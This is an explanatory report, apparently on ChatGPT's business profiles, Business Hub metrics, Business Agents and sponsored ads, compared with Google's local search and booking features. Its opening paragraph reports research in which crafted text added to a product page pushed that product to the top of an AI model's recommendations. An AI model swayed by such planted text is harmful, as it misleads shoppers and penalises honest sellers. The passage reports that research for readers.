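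Sellers can also try to influence AI answers by changing their own pages. Pitenin cites a 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics, quotations from sources and more authoritative wording made a page up to about 40% more visible in AI answers. A later review by Martinez found that this holds only if the AI system has already retrieved the page. Kumar and Lakkaraju pushed a rarely recommended product to the top of an AI model's answer by adding specially constructed text to the product's page. An honest shoe company may lose customers to a competitor that uses this trick.

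### Wrong cities and closed restaurants

A recommendation doesn't help a customer if the business isn't there. Ibrahim and Zaki checked each provider the OpenAI model named against an official American register for the same city. The table shows the share they could match.

| Type of provider | Web search off | Web search on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
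| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Financial advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

The true accuracy is higher than these figures because the method missed practices in the suburbs and firms that had changed their names, but those misses can't explain the whole gap for doctors. With search off, the model often invented a doctor and a street address. Nearly half of the unmatched names belonged to a real clinician in another city, though some of those matches are coincidences involving common names. If an answer about a doctor has no links, ChatGPT may not have searched, so patients have reason to be wary of it.

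Models do better with restaurants. Ibrahim and Zaki found 96% of the restaurants their model named on Google Maps with web search off and 99.5% with it on, and Pitenin found only one name in Bali that a system had probably invented. Chen and colleagues got much worse results when they asked for restaurants without supplying a list. Of the restaurants that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna named, 24.3% couldn't be matched to a real local restaurant, and web search clearly improved the results in only two of five cities. Their questions were about individual neighbourhoods, so a model couldn't just name the city's famous restaurants. Their method may also have counted some real restaurants as invented because they were just outside the neighbourhood or missing from the reference database.

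In Bali, closed venues were a bigger problem than invented ones. The four systems recommended permanently closed places 93 times. Good reviews and enthusiastic articles help a café get recommended, and they stay online after it closes. Neither Pitenin nor Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether the systems gave the right opening hours, so their work can't show how often "open now" would be wrong.

### Does claiming a profile help?

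According to Sterling, OpenAI says that claiming a profile doesn't guarantee a business a ranking or an appearance in ChatGPT's answers. Sterling suspects that claiming one still brings "some improved visibility" and thinks most businesses should probably do it, but doesn't give a reason for the suspicion. No published test since the launch appears to have settled whether it does improve visibility.

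The earlier research partly supports each view. A claimed profile can give ChatGPT current hours, products and prices, and Bali venues that listed their price level did better. But a profile doesn't add reviews or articles on other websites, which also mattered for those venues. Pitenin separately tested entries in Foursquare's open database of places and found no benefit. A profile that OpenAI runs itself may well count for more than a Foursquare entry, but the result suggests that another listing doesn't necessarily lead to more recommendations.

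To test whether claiming a profile makes ChatGPT show a business more often, an owner would have to ask ChatGPT many times before claiming it and many times after. If a café appeared in 3 of 10 answers before the claim and 5 of 10 after, chance could easily explain the rise. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a rise from 30 in 100 to 50 in 100, but the owner would still have to check that similar cafés without a claimed profile hadn't also started appearing more often.

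## What mentions, views and clicks measure

Business Hub reports on customers' real conversations with ChatGPT. An owner who asks ChatGPT the same question 100 times learns how it answers that question, but customers may be asking something else. Until Business Hub opened, companies had no figures from OpenAI itself about ChatGPT's unpaid answers, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*.

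The new figures are easy to misread because they count appearances and clicks, not customers. Some also have names similar to Google metrics that are defined differently.

### The four figures in Business Hub

Business Hub shows the owner mentions, profile views, website clicks and discovery topics for the past seven or 28 days. Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Business Hub* (2026) locates them on a tab called "Brand insights", along with a chart of mentions over time. A 28-day period always has four Saturdays, so a restaurant can compare one period with the next without allowing for an extra weekend.

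Semrush's *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks* reports that a brand name alone doesn't count as a mention, whereas Everything-PR defines mentions as the number of times ChatGPT named the business. Semrush sells its own tools for tracking brands in AI answers, so it has a reason to point out gaps in OpenAI's figures, but the rule makes sense. If ChatGPT writes only "Crown Dental", OpenAI can't easily tell which of two practices with that name should get the mention. Something else probably has to identify the business, such as a link to its website or profile, so the count could be lower than the number of times ChatGPT names the business.

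Kanchwala describes mentions as how often a business comes up in ChatGPT's answers. On that basis, mentions could outnumber people, since one customer who asks about a candle shop and then asks three follow-up questions could produce four. A mention also isn't necessarily a recommendation, because an answer might describe the shop's candles as overpriced.

Kanchwala describes profile views as the number of users who view the business's profile. That suggests OpenAI counts people, but it's unclear whether someone who opens the profile on Monday and again on Friday counts once or twice.

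Website clicks are clicks on links to the business's site. Rijo warns that a click is not a confirmed visit. For example, the customer may close the page before it loads.

Business Hub lists a business's top five discovery topics, which OpenAI, as quoted by Schwartz, describes as "common themes across conversations where their website is cited". Sterling describes them more broadly, as topics from conversations in which the business was mentioned or appeared. Under OpenAI's wording, a plumber without a website might have no discovery topics, even if ChatGPT often suggests calling them.

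### What OpenAI withholds, and why

Business Hub doesn't show owners what customers typed or what ChatGPT replied, and OpenAI cites privacy as the reason. OpenAI combines the figures from many conversations and, according to Kanchwala, shows them only when there is enough activity to protect users. Everything-PR says OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much activity is enough.

A small business's discovery topics could reveal what an individual customer asked ChatGPT. Suppose only one person in a small town asks about divorce solicitors in a given week, and the local solicitor gets a new enquiry the next day. If Business Hub then listed "hiding savings from a spouse" as a discovery topic, the solicitor could guess who had asked about it. The same topic drawn from 300 conversations would reveal very little about any one person.

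Privacy is a weaker explanation for the lack of figures on competitors, because a competitor's total from thousands of conversations wouldn't identify any user. OpenAI may want to protect the competitor's commercial information, or it may not have built the feature yet.

The activity threshold will affect small businesses most. A solicitor who sees no figures can't tell whether ChatGPT never mentioned the practice or mentioned it a few times. Many owners could be in this position, since the AI systems in the Bali study never recommended most venues there.

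Larger businesses get figures but can't see why they change. If a restaurant corrects its hours and its mentions rise by a fifth, the owner can't tell whether ChatGPT has started suggesting it for late dinners or more people asked about restaurants that month. The owner's test questions might also add to the count, unless OpenAI filters them out.

### How Google's figures compare

Google gives managers of verified profiles a longer list of figures, and more of them measure what customers do. Its help page, *Understand your Business Profile performance*, defines each one. The table matches the main figures with their nearest equivalents in Business Hub.

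| Google figure | What Google counts | Nearest figure in Business Hub | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Search terms for which the profile appeared | Discovery topics | No |
| Views | People who viewed the profile, at most once a day each | Profile views | Roughly |
| Website clicks | Clicks on the profile's website link | Website clicks | Partly |
| Calls | Clicks on the profile's call button | None | No |
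| Direction requests | People who asked for directions | None | No |
| Bookings | Bookings completed through a booking provider | None | No |
| None | Not applicable | Mentions | No |

Google's biggest advantage here is that it shows businesses which searches people used to find them. A dentist who sees that people found the practice by typing "emergency dentist Leeds" can make sure the profile shows whether the practice takes emergencies. A discovery topic such as "dental care" would be much less useful. However, Google updates the search terms only at the start of each month, and they can take up to five days to appear.

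Google counts the people who view a profile. Someone who opens a café's profile five times on Monday adds one view, although using both a phone and a computer may add another. If OpenAI also counts people, its figure and Google's can be roughly compared.

Comparing website clicks probably favours ChatGPT, even though they look like the best match between the two services. Google counts only clicks on the website link in the profile, not clicks on ordinary search results for the same site. Everything-PR describes OpenAI's figure as covering links to the site, without limiting it to those in the profile. Advertising can tilt the comparison towards Google, because its performance data includes activity from Google Ads. A shop that doubles its Google advertising may get more clicks there without becoming more popular in unpaid results.

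None of these Google figures is equivalent to mentions. Google counts views of the profile, not every appearance of the business on Google, so an AI Overview that names a café shouldn't add a view unless the reader opens the café's profile. An owner who compares 2,000 mentions with 800 Google views is comparing appearances in text with people who opened the profile.

Counts of calls, direction requests and bookings bring Google closer to measuring customers. Google adjusts the count of direction requests for repeated taps, cancellations and spam. Bookings are the strongest evidence of the three because the customer has completed one, but they appear only if the business uses a booking provider. Calls are weaker evidence because the fuller definition counts clicks on the call button, although Google's *Track your store's Business Profile performance in Merchant Center* describes them as the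 number of times people call. The count therefore includes clicks that end in a busy signal and misses customers who read the number off a computer screen and dial it.

Google also lets owners look further back. According to an older Google help page, they could see six months of data, which would let a garden centre compare spring with summer. To do the same with Business Hub, the garden centre would have to write down its figures every 28 days.

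### A shop and a plumber

All the figures in this example are invented. An online candle shop and a plumber, both in Ohio, have claimed profiles in ChatGPT. The plumber has a small website, but ChatGPT usually gives the phone number in its answer, so most customers just call.

| Over 28 days | Candle shop | Plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 2,000 | 200 |
| Website clicks | 60 | 2 |
| Click rate | 3% | 1% |
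| Calls from people who read ChatGPT's answer | 0 | 8 |
| Resulting sales | 2 orders at $30 | 5 jobs at $200 |
| Revenue | $60 | $1,000 |
| Revenue per mention | $0.03 | $5 |

The click rate is clicks divided by mentions, so the shop's is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. Business Hub gives the owners enough information to work out only the first three rows. On those rows the shop looks three times as successful as the plumber, even though ChatGPT has brought the plumber nearly 17 times as much money.

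The click rate may understate ChatGPT's value to the shop too. Someone who reads about the candles on a phone might type the shop's address into a laptop that evening. Four more $30 orders like this would raise the shop's revenue from ChatGPT to $180, but the number of clicks would stay at 60. But clicks can also overstate ChatGPT's contribution. If one of the two original buyers was a regular customer who used ChatGPT only to find the website again, the shop would probably have made that sale anyway.

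Suppose the plumber also has a Google Business Profile, which records 30 calls in the same period. Perhaps three of the eight people who read ChatGPT's answer then looked up the plumber's reviews on Google and called from there. Google includes those three in its 30 calls, and the other five appear in neither dashboard. Google deserves some credit for the three, since the reviews may have persuaded them, but the dashboards seem to show that Google brought in all 30 callers and ChatGPT brought in none. Asking each caller "Where did you find us?" would tell the plumber more than the click rate does, even if some callers misremember.

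The click rate also depends on OpenAI's counting rule. If ChatGPT gave the candle shop's bare name in another 1,000 answers and OpenAI didn't count them, the shop's click rate across all 3,000 answers would be 2% instead of 3%.

There is no good benchmark yet for a normal click rate. A picture caption in Rijo's launch report gives 690 mentions and 24 clicks over 28 days, a rate of 3.5%, but doesn't identify the business. According to Everything-PR, the first live dashboards users shared had much lower click rates than OpenAI's own example. These early examples may not be typical either, because people choose which dashboards to share and businesses below the activity threshold have no figures to post.

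### Why mentions don't show market share

Whether 2,000 mentions is a lot for the candle shop depends on how many people asked ChatGPT about buying candles. If we assume for simplicity that ChatGPT mentions the shop at most once in a conversation, the shop came up in 20% of relevant conversations if there were 10,000 of them, but only 2% if there were 100,000. Business Hub would show 2,000 mentions in both cases.

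Growth in mentions can mislead in the same way. If the shop's mentions rise from 2,000 to 2,400 in the next period, its owner will see a 20% increase. But if relevant conversations have doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, the share that mentions the shop has fallen from 20% to 12%.

OpenAI could publish the number of relevant conversations, but it would first have to decide which ones are relevant. Someone who asks for a housewarming present might be happy with a candle without using the word. Dividing the shop's mentions by those of all candle shops would require its competitors' figures, and the result would still be the shop's share of attention in ChatGPT rather than its share of candle sales.

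### What the figures add

Schwartz was most pleased about the clicks ("Yes, we get click data!"), while Sterling called the data "pretty thin". Neely (2026), in *Business representation inside ChatGPT*, also calls the insights thin and accepts that there is a fair case for waiting. Neely still favours claiming a profile, because it costs almost nothing and a bad description in ChatGPT could be expensive. That is a good reason to correct the profile, but it doesn't make the figures more informative. Claiming a profile also takes a little effort for an owner who has to find business papers and pass an identity check.

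The figures are still useful alongside the estimates that companies could already buy. Tools for tracking AI visibility send ChatGPT a set of chosen questions and record the answers, so they can show the full answer and the competitors in it. The software vendor Dageno distinguishes between a brand mention, where the answer names the company, and a citation, where it links to or identifies a page on the company's website. The tools' weakness is that somebody has to choose the questions. A tool might find the candle shop in 30% of answers about soy candles, but that would be of little use if hardly anyone asks about them.

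A website's own visitor statistics can also show many of the people who arrive from ChatGPT, but not those who read the shop's name and didn't click. For those people, Business Hub's mentions are the only count based on real use.

Business Hub can also help an owner choose better questions for the outside tools. If "housewarming gifts" is one of the candle shop's discovery topics, the owner can use a tool to ask ChatGPT for housewarming gifts in several wordings, many times each, and see which other shops it suggests.

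## Business Agents and their use as advertisements

Since November, customers have been able to open a business's profile and put questions to its Business Agent, if the business has built one. For example, a customer who sees a candle shop in a ChatGPT answer can ask the shop's agent whether the shop takes back candles that arrive cracked, instead of asking ChatGPT or looking on the shop's website. The agent is free to build, but the business can pay for an advertisement that opens it.

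### How an agent differs from ChatGPT's own answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a soy candle under $30. ChatGPT writes its own answer, which might name three shops and describe one as overpriced. Each shop's profile gives facts such as its contact details and products. A Business Agent talks with customers on behalf of one shop and follows that shop's guidelines, so it probably won't recommend a competitor's cheaper candle.

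Like a Business Agent, a chatbot on a shop's own website serves a single business, but the shop chooses the software and can usually read the conversations. OpenAI runs Business Agents inside ChatGPT and doesn't show the conversations to the business.

OpenAI labels the agent's chat and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers, according to Constantin. Customers need that separation because they reach the agent from a conversation in which ChatGPT may have been comparing shops for them. Someone who misses the label could mistake a sales pitch for neutral advice from ChatGPT.

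### Building an agent

Agents are open only to eligible e-commerce and online-service companies in the United States, which excludes local trades such as plumbing. Schwartz (2026), who runs a web-services firm in New York, reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* that he tried to open the agent builder and got a notice that OpenAI was extending it to "different types of businesses" in stages. Even an American online business may therefore have to wait.

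OpenAI tells businesses that the agent answers with their "product and policy information, using guidelines you control". The policies would include delivery times and returns. Schwartz reproduced a screenshot of the builder from Lily Ray, who found the set-up fairly easy because the builder took many of its suggestions from the company's website. The owner still has to read those suggestions, because the builder could suggest an old returns policy if it is still on the website.

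The advertising version, which Juozas Kaziukėnas spotted in July, revealed more technical detail. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) reports that OpenAI first collects text from the company's website to learn its common customer questions and support information. The advertiser then writes instructions for the agent and can connect a product feed or tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to get data from other software. With such a tool, an agent could check whether a candle is in stock now instead of relying on last night's file.

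Kaziukėnas said the agents use the same technology as custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. All of this was in the advertising tools of a few selected companies, so the free builder may not include every option.

### Chewy's agent and the dog toys

The first agent that outsiders described in use belonged to Chewy, a large American online pet shop. Kaziukėnas found a "Start chat" button on Chewy's verified profile and asked the agent for dog toys. It refused because it didn't have "a live Chewy product catalog connected". Schwartz entered the same query but couldn't reproduce the result.

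Chewy's agent isn't much use to shoppers if it can't suggest a dog toy, and ChatGPT itself could probably have found some on Chewy's website. But the agent's reply stated that it had no catalogue, which was better than giving a made-up toy and price.

One conversation in the first week can't show how well the agents work in general, and Chewy may not have connected its products yet. But a business can have a blue check mark and a chat button even if its agent has no product data, so an owner should ask the agent for a few products before customers do.

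### Rules, privacy and mistakes

Constantin lists the main rules for agents. They must say that they are AI, keep prices accurate, and avoid pressure tactics, which presumably include false claims that an item is almost sold out. They also need the customer's explicit approval before making a purchase or sharing personal data.

The rule on prices is easy to break by accident. If the candle shop raises a price on Friday evening and its feed doesn't update until Monday, the agent may quote the old price all weekend. A connection to live data would reduce that risk.

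According to the notice that Kaziukėnas saw, a business can't see customers' chats or personal information and gets only overall usage trends to help it improve the agent. This protects the privacy of a customer who asks a pharmacy's agent about an embarrassing condition, but it also makes the agent's mistakes harder to find. If the candle shop's agent wrongly tells 50 people that they can return used candles, the owner may not find out until the returns arrive.

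Such mistakes can cost a business money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. In a similar dispute over a Business Agent, the customer might have a copy of the chat while the shop has none.

Customers may still choose to identify themselves. The advertising version that Kaziukėnas described could collect sales leads through forms written by the advertiser. Someone who filled in a form to ask about 200 candles for a wedding would give the shop a name and email address, but the rest of the chat would stay private.

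### How an agent becomes an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It shows them only to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It chooses ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. By 11 August, it had extended ads to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

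An ordinary ChatGPT ad resembles other online ads. According to TechWyse's *ChatGPT Ads Could Make the Landing Page Optional*, it appears below a relevant answer, with an image, a short description and a link to the advertiser's website. Advertisers can pay per thousand appearances or per click. Per-click payment became available in May, when OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) also announced a self-service Ads Manager. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) points out that this tool matters most to small businesses that can't afford to have an agency buy their ads.

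The campaign type Kaziukėnas found in July linked to an agent instead of a website. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* suggested that such an agent could recommend products, schedule appointments or identify serious enquiries before anyone visited the advertiser's site.

OpenAI announced the test on 16 September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, under the name Sponsored Agents. Schwartz (2026) reported it the same day in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*. In the same announcement, OpenAI connected ChatGPT's advertising to Shopify and to HubSpot, whose software keeps companies' customer records. Since November, companies have been able to sponsor the free Business Agents they have built, so customers can reach an agent through either the company's profile or an ad.

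Whether a Sponsored Agent is worth buying depends on how many customers it persuades to buy. Suppose the candle shop pays $1 a click for 100 clicks. (These figures are invented, and they assume that OpenAI charges for a Sponsored Agent by the click.) With an ordinary ad, all 100 people go to the website and three buy a $30 candle, which brings in $90. With a Sponsored Agent, perhaps only 40 continue from the chat to the website, where they have to pay. The agent is the better choice if five of them buy a candle, which brings in $150, but the ordinary ad is better if only two do, which brings in $60.

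Local businesses have less to gain for now. OpenAI doesn't allow ads near sensitive topics such as health. Even if it later let dentists build agents, this rule would probably keep ads out of many conversations about finding a dentist.

### How much OpenAI needs from advertising

ChatGPT's advertising passed a $1 billion annual run rate in August. That figure projects current income over a full year, so it equals about $83 million a month.

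Axios reported in May that OpenAI aimed to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2026 goal looks difficult. If OpenAI earned no more than $83 million in any month from February to July, it had earned at most $500 million by the end of July. It would then need at least $400 million a month for the rest of the year, nearly five times the August rate.

Goals this large give OpenAI a reason to turn businesses with free profiles into advertisers and a temptation to favour those that pay.

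### Does paying affect recommendations?

Constantin, citing the trade publication Digiday, reports OpenAI's position that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends a business. The February advertising rules contain a broader claim, that ads "do not influence the answers" at all. That would also cover how favourably ChatGPT describes a business and where it places the business in a list.

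Both statements apply only to ChatGPT's own answers. An advertiser still gets more attention than a competitor that doesn't pay, because its ad can appear under an answer that doesn't mention the advertiser. A Sponsored Agent's advice also isn't independent, because the agent follows the advertiser's guidelines once the customer clicks.

Advertisers might also appear more often in ChatGPT's unpaid answers for reasons other than payment. A shop preparing a campaign may connect its product feed and correct its prices, which may give ChatGPT better information to use. A competitor could make the same changes without buying an ad.

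Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI has since dropped, was previously a factor in how ChatGPT chose between shops, and OpenAI took a fee from sellers on purchases made through it. That doesn't contradict a promise about advertising, but it does mean that businesses should read the promise narrowly and look again whenever OpenAI introduces another paid service.

Outsiders could test the promise by recruiting, say, 40 similar online shops that had never advertised in ChatGPT and having 20 of them, chosen at random, start advertising. For each of the 40 shops, they would ask ChatGPT 100 relevant questions before the ads ran and 100 while they ran, then count how often the unpaid part of the answer recommended the shop. If the rate rose from 30% to 40% for the advertisers and stayed at 30% for the others, the likely cause would be payment or something that came with it.

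All 40 shops would have to keep their feeds and websites equally up to date, or the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from payment or from better data. The researchers should use new accounts on both the Free plan, which shows ads, and the Plus plan, which doesn't, in case any effect appears only where OpenAI sells advertising.

The mentions in Business Hub would be a poor substitute, because a successful campaign makes more people aware of the candle shop. Some of them will ask ChatGPT about it by name, so its mentions will rise even if OpenAI keeps its promise.

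The experiment could also miss a broader bias. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a way that favoured the sort of shop that tends to advertise, the 20 shops that didn't pay would benefit as much as the 20 that did. An auditor would need access to OpenAI's training methods and the data ChatGPT uses to choose businesses to detect this bias. For now, businesses have OpenAI's word and a plausible commercial reason for it to be true, because people might use ChatGPT less if they stopped trusting its answers.

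### Google's agent for sellers

Google also has a product called Business Agent, which lets shoppers chat with a brand in Google Search. Google's *Get started with Business Agent* describes it as a virtual sales assistant. Google developed it from a feature introduced in 2025 for merchants in the United States, Canada, Australia and India. The new version is starting in the United States.

| | OpenAI's Business Agent | Google's Business Agent |
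|---|---|---|
| Who can have one | Eligible US e-commerce and online-service companies | Eligible merchants, starting in the US |
| Main sources | Product and policy information from the business | Merchant Center data and the merchant's website |
| How a customer finds it | "Start chat" on the profile, or an ad | "Ask" button after a search for the brand |
| If the business does nothing | No agent | Standard agent with Google's branding |
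| What the business can set | Guidelines for answers | Tone, greeting, suggested questions, colours and support contact |

A merchant on Google may therefore already have an agent without asking for one. The owner can turn off the customised version, but this would presumably restore the standard one. In ChatGPT, the chat button appears only if the business has created an agent.

Google's agent mainly serves people who already know the brand, because they have to search for it first. OpenAI's agent can reach people who ask ChatGPT for a product, such as a soy candle, without naming a brand. This makes OpenAI's agent more useful for winning new customers, provided ChatGPT mentions the business in its answer.

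Neither product is much use to a local service business such as a plumber. Google's agent depends on Merchant Center instead of the Business Profile, and Google's example questions include what a rug is made of and how many boxes of tiles a kitchen wall needs. Both companies have started with commercial discovery, where a catalogue can answer many questions, rather than local discovery, where a customer may want to know whether a plumber can come on Tuesday.

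### Google's paid local placements

Google's advertising for local businesses is much more developed than ChatGPT's. A restaurant can pay for a sponsored place among the local results or a promoted pin on the map. A plumber can buy Local Services Ads, for which Google checks the business and usually charges per lead, meaning a call or message from a potential customer. A lead is closer to a booked job than a click that opens a chat.

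Google's local ads can show the address, hours and reviews from a company's free Business Profile, and since late 2024 businesses have generally needed a verified profile to run Local Services Ads. OpenAI similarly lets companies sponsor the agents on their free ChatGPT profiles.

In its advice to businesses, Google similarly says that nobody can pay for a better local ranking. As in ChatGPT, this applies only to the unpaid results, so a plumber can rank first among them and still appear below several competitors who bought ads.

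### Do free listings become paid channels?

Neely expects profiles in ChatGPT to develop as Google My Business and online marketplaces did. Neely says these began with free listings and turned them into paid channels, and that businesses that had ignored them "ended up renting their own visibility back at a higher price". Neely gives no figures for this, but Google's history provides some evidence.

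Google's product search is the clearest case. Retailers could list their products on it for free from 2002. In 2012, Google renamed it Google Shopping and began charging for listings in the United States, so shops that had relied on free listings had to buy ads or disappear from the service.

Local listings changed less abruptly. In 2015, Google cut the usual number of businesses in the map pack from seven to three, so a café that usually ranked fifth lost its free place on the first page of results. A year later, Google announced new ads for Maps, including promoted pins, which gave businesses more ways to pay for a place. In 2020, it also tested charging $50 a month for a "Google Guaranteed" badge on a profile.

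But the profile is still free, sixteen years after Google started selling $25 Tags as an add-on. Google dropped the Tags in 2011, and in 2020 it partly reversed its change to product search by bringing free listings back to the Shopping tab. The history therefore supports a weaker claim than Neely's. Google usually kept the free listing and sold more of the space around it.

Claiming a Google profile early did not protect a business when the map pack shrank in 2015. A café that had claimed its listing in 2010 faced the same smaller pack as one that had waited, and Google doesn't give early claimants a discount on ads. The early café may have had more reviews by then, and so less need to advertise, but it would have had to earn those reviews.

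OpenAI was testing paid Sponsored Agents in ChatGPT two months before it offered Business Agents for free, so business owners already know it will sell access to customers. They have reason to watch for new limits on free access. OpenAI could start charging for Business Agents, which Kanchwala describes as free only at launch. It could also name fewer businesses in each answer or move ads above the answer.

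None of this is a reason to buy ads now or to hurry to build an agent. An agent takes more work than a profile because someone has to check its answers and keep its product information current. A shop that gets few customer questions can reasonably wait.

Neely also asks how much a business is willing to depend on a platform to reach its customers. The candle shop can limit that dependence by inviting buyers to join its own mailing list. It could then tell them about its Christmas candles without paying OpenAI or Google to reach them again.

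## Booking and buying through Google and ChatGPT

A customer who finds a hairdresser through Google or ChatGPT usually still has to contact the salon, book a time and pay. A platform can help with a step without completing it. For example, a "Book" button may make the appointment itself, or it may only open the salon's website, where the customer has to finish booking.

The table shows what each platform could do by late November 2026 for customers in the United States, where both companies tend to start.

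| Step | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Find a business | Yes | Yes |
| Contact it | Call button on the profile; Google can also phone some businesses itself | Gives contact details; some online sellers have a Business Agent |
| Book | Hotels, and some restaurants and local services, through partners | No booking feature for local businesses announced |
| Pay | Hotels and some online shops | Only with ChatGPT Wallet, for Pro subscribers |

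### Google's changes before 10 November

Google was adding bookings and orders to its AI products months before OpenAI launched business profiles. On 27 August, Byers announced in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (2026) that travellers could book a hotel inside AI Mode. The feature started in the United States with ten partners, according to Rijo's *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (2026). The hotel remains the merchant of record, meaning it appears as the seller on the customer's card statement and handles refunds.

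Google also extended Ask Maps to takeaway food in August. In *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*, Google gives the example of someone who wants to collect a spicy noodle dish on the way home. Ask Maps finds open restaurants along the route and puts the dish in an online cart, but the customer still has to review and complete the order. The feature began with restaurants that use ordering software from Square or Toast.

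In October, Google began letting restaurants choose which food-ordering companies have links on their Business Profiles, according to Position Zéro's *Google simplifie la gestion des liens de réservation* (2026). Before that, an owner who wanted to remove a link might have had to contact the ordering company or send Google a support request.

Google next added booking buttons to the home-service listings in AI Mode, as Schwartz (2026) reported on 5 November in *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration*. The buttons work through Angi, Thumbtack, Housecall and Jobber, with ServiceTitan to follow, so a plumber who uses none of these companies doesn't get one.

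Google made two smaller changes the next day. In Japan, it added a restaurant search to AI Mode that finds available tables for a given time and party size, as HelenTech reported in *Google 検索の AI モード、日本でもレストランの予約検索機能を提供開始* (2026). Southern (2026) reported in *Google Gemini Business Profile Tools Are Coming To Workspace* that companies with Google's paid office software would be able to manage their profiles through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The Gemini tools may save owners time, but customers can't book through them.

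### Ask Maps starts looking for appointments

On 16 November, Google announced a way to find local appointments through Ask Maps, the change that matters most to a hair salon (Khorasani, 2026, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep*). It covers beauty, pet care, car repair and home repair, according to Newsroom America's *Google Maps Adds AI Trip Itineraries and Appointment Booking for the Holidays* (2026). A customer can ask for a nail appointment nearby at 4 p.m. and get a list of open slots at several businesses. Ask Maps can also call businesses for the customer.

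Reports differ on whether those calls end in a booking. Holt (2026) states that they do in the headline *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them*, and Steele (2026), in *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*, also describes Ask Maps as handling the booking. Newsroom America's summary of Google's announcement mentions finding appointments online and calling businesses, but not booking by phone.

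Google's older calling features work in different ways. Someone who searches Google for a hair salon may see an option to have AI check prices. Google then phones several salons and emails the customer their prices and free times, usually within about 30 minutes. Google warns that this "will not create a booking", so the customer has to contact the chosen salon. Separately, Google Assistant can ask a hairdresser for an appointment at a particular time. Google hasn't explained which of these features the Ask Maps calls resemble, so customers should wait for a confirmation before they set off.

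Ask Maps reached Britain and about 30 other European countries on the same day, but without the appointment feature. Someone in Leeds can use it to check which restaurants on a saved list have a table for five in the next half hour, but not yet to find a haircut appointment.

AI Mode changed twice more in November, but neither change lets customers book or buy anything new. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that Google gave Pro subscribers a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and stopped showing the model's name at the top of the screen. On 23 November, Google began letting users connect Google Wallet to AI Mode, according to ケータイ Watch's *Google検索「AIモード」、Googleウォレットやドライブと連携できるように* (2026). This connection helps personalize AI Mode's answers and doesn't add a way to pay.

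### The booking-link control, and its timing

Also on 23 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Business Profiles Adds Third-Party Controls For Appointment Bookings & Dinner Reservations* that Google had extended October's food-ordering control to appointments and restaurant reservations. Lisa Landsman, who works with small businesses at Google, had announced the change on LinkedIn. Owners can now turn a booking company's link off or back on from their dashboard without contacting the company or Google.

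That was 13 days after OpenAI launched its profiles. Google doesn't appear to have separately changed booking links in the week of 10 November, since Landsman names only the food-ordering control as a forerunner and presents the rest as new.

There is no evidence that any of these changes was a response to OpenAI. Hotel booking, food ordering and home-service booking all came before 10 November. Ask Maps began looking for appointments six days after that date, which is very little time to build such a feature, and Google (2025) had already described a similar feature that phones local shops to check their stock. On the booking links, Landsman says that restaurant owners liked the food-ordering control and almost all asked for the same control for appointments and reservations.

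### Why owners care about booking links

A booking company that connects to Google can have its own button on a salon's profile, and some of these buttons cost the salon money. Map Observer's *Manage Google Business Profile Booking Settings & Links* (2026) warns that owners who don't check the buttons may pay unwanted commissions and lose control over how customers reach them.

As a made-up example, suppose a salon gets ten bookings a month through a company that takes 20% of each $60 haircut. The salon keeps $480 of the $600. If it turns off the link and eight of the ten customers book directly instead, it still gets $480. Leaving aside the cost of cutting hair, the salon breaks even if the share of customers who book directly equals 100% minus the commission rate, and gains if the share is higher.

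Customers who searched for the salon by name will probably still book if the button disappears, so the salon gains little from paying commission on them. Customers who chose the salon because a booking app already had their card details are harder to keep. Landsman similarly advises owners to keep a mix of partners, because some customers have saved details or loyalty points with them. An owner who isn't sure can turn a link off for a month, preferably one more typical than December, and count the bookings.

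Outdated links can also cause trouble, even when no commission is involved. If a salon has stopped using a booking company but the old link still works, a customer may book a time when nobody is free. The new control lets the owner remove that link from the Google profile. It presumably doesn't cancel the salon's contract or delete its page on the booking company's website, so the owner may have to do both separately.

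A salon may also not receive its customers' contact details. The company that runs the booking page collects the customer's name, email address and phone number, and its contract with the salon determines how much it passes on. If the salon receives only "Anna, 4 p.m.", it can't write to Anna when her stylist moves to another branch, but the booking company can, and it can also tell her about a cheaper salon nearby.

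The same issue affects the home-service buttons in AI Mode. Map Observer's *Google AI Search Home Services Booking* (2026) distinguishes marketplaces, such as Angi and Thumbtack, from scheduling software, such as Jobber and Housecall Pro. A booking through scheduling software usually goes straight into the plumber's calendar, and the plumber deals with the customer directly. A marketplace is an intermediary and may offer the same job to several plumbers. This distinction is sound, although the article misdates the change to 2024 and places the buttons in AI Overviews instead of AI Mode.

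Map Observer also expects customers to book from the AI answer before they reach the map results, which would hurt a plumber who ranks well on the map but has no booking button. That is plausible when a customer has a burst pipe, but the article gives no figures on how many customers book this way. Landsman mentions only the listing, so it is also unclear whether an owner who turns off a company's link on the profile removes that company's button from AI Mode too.

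### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

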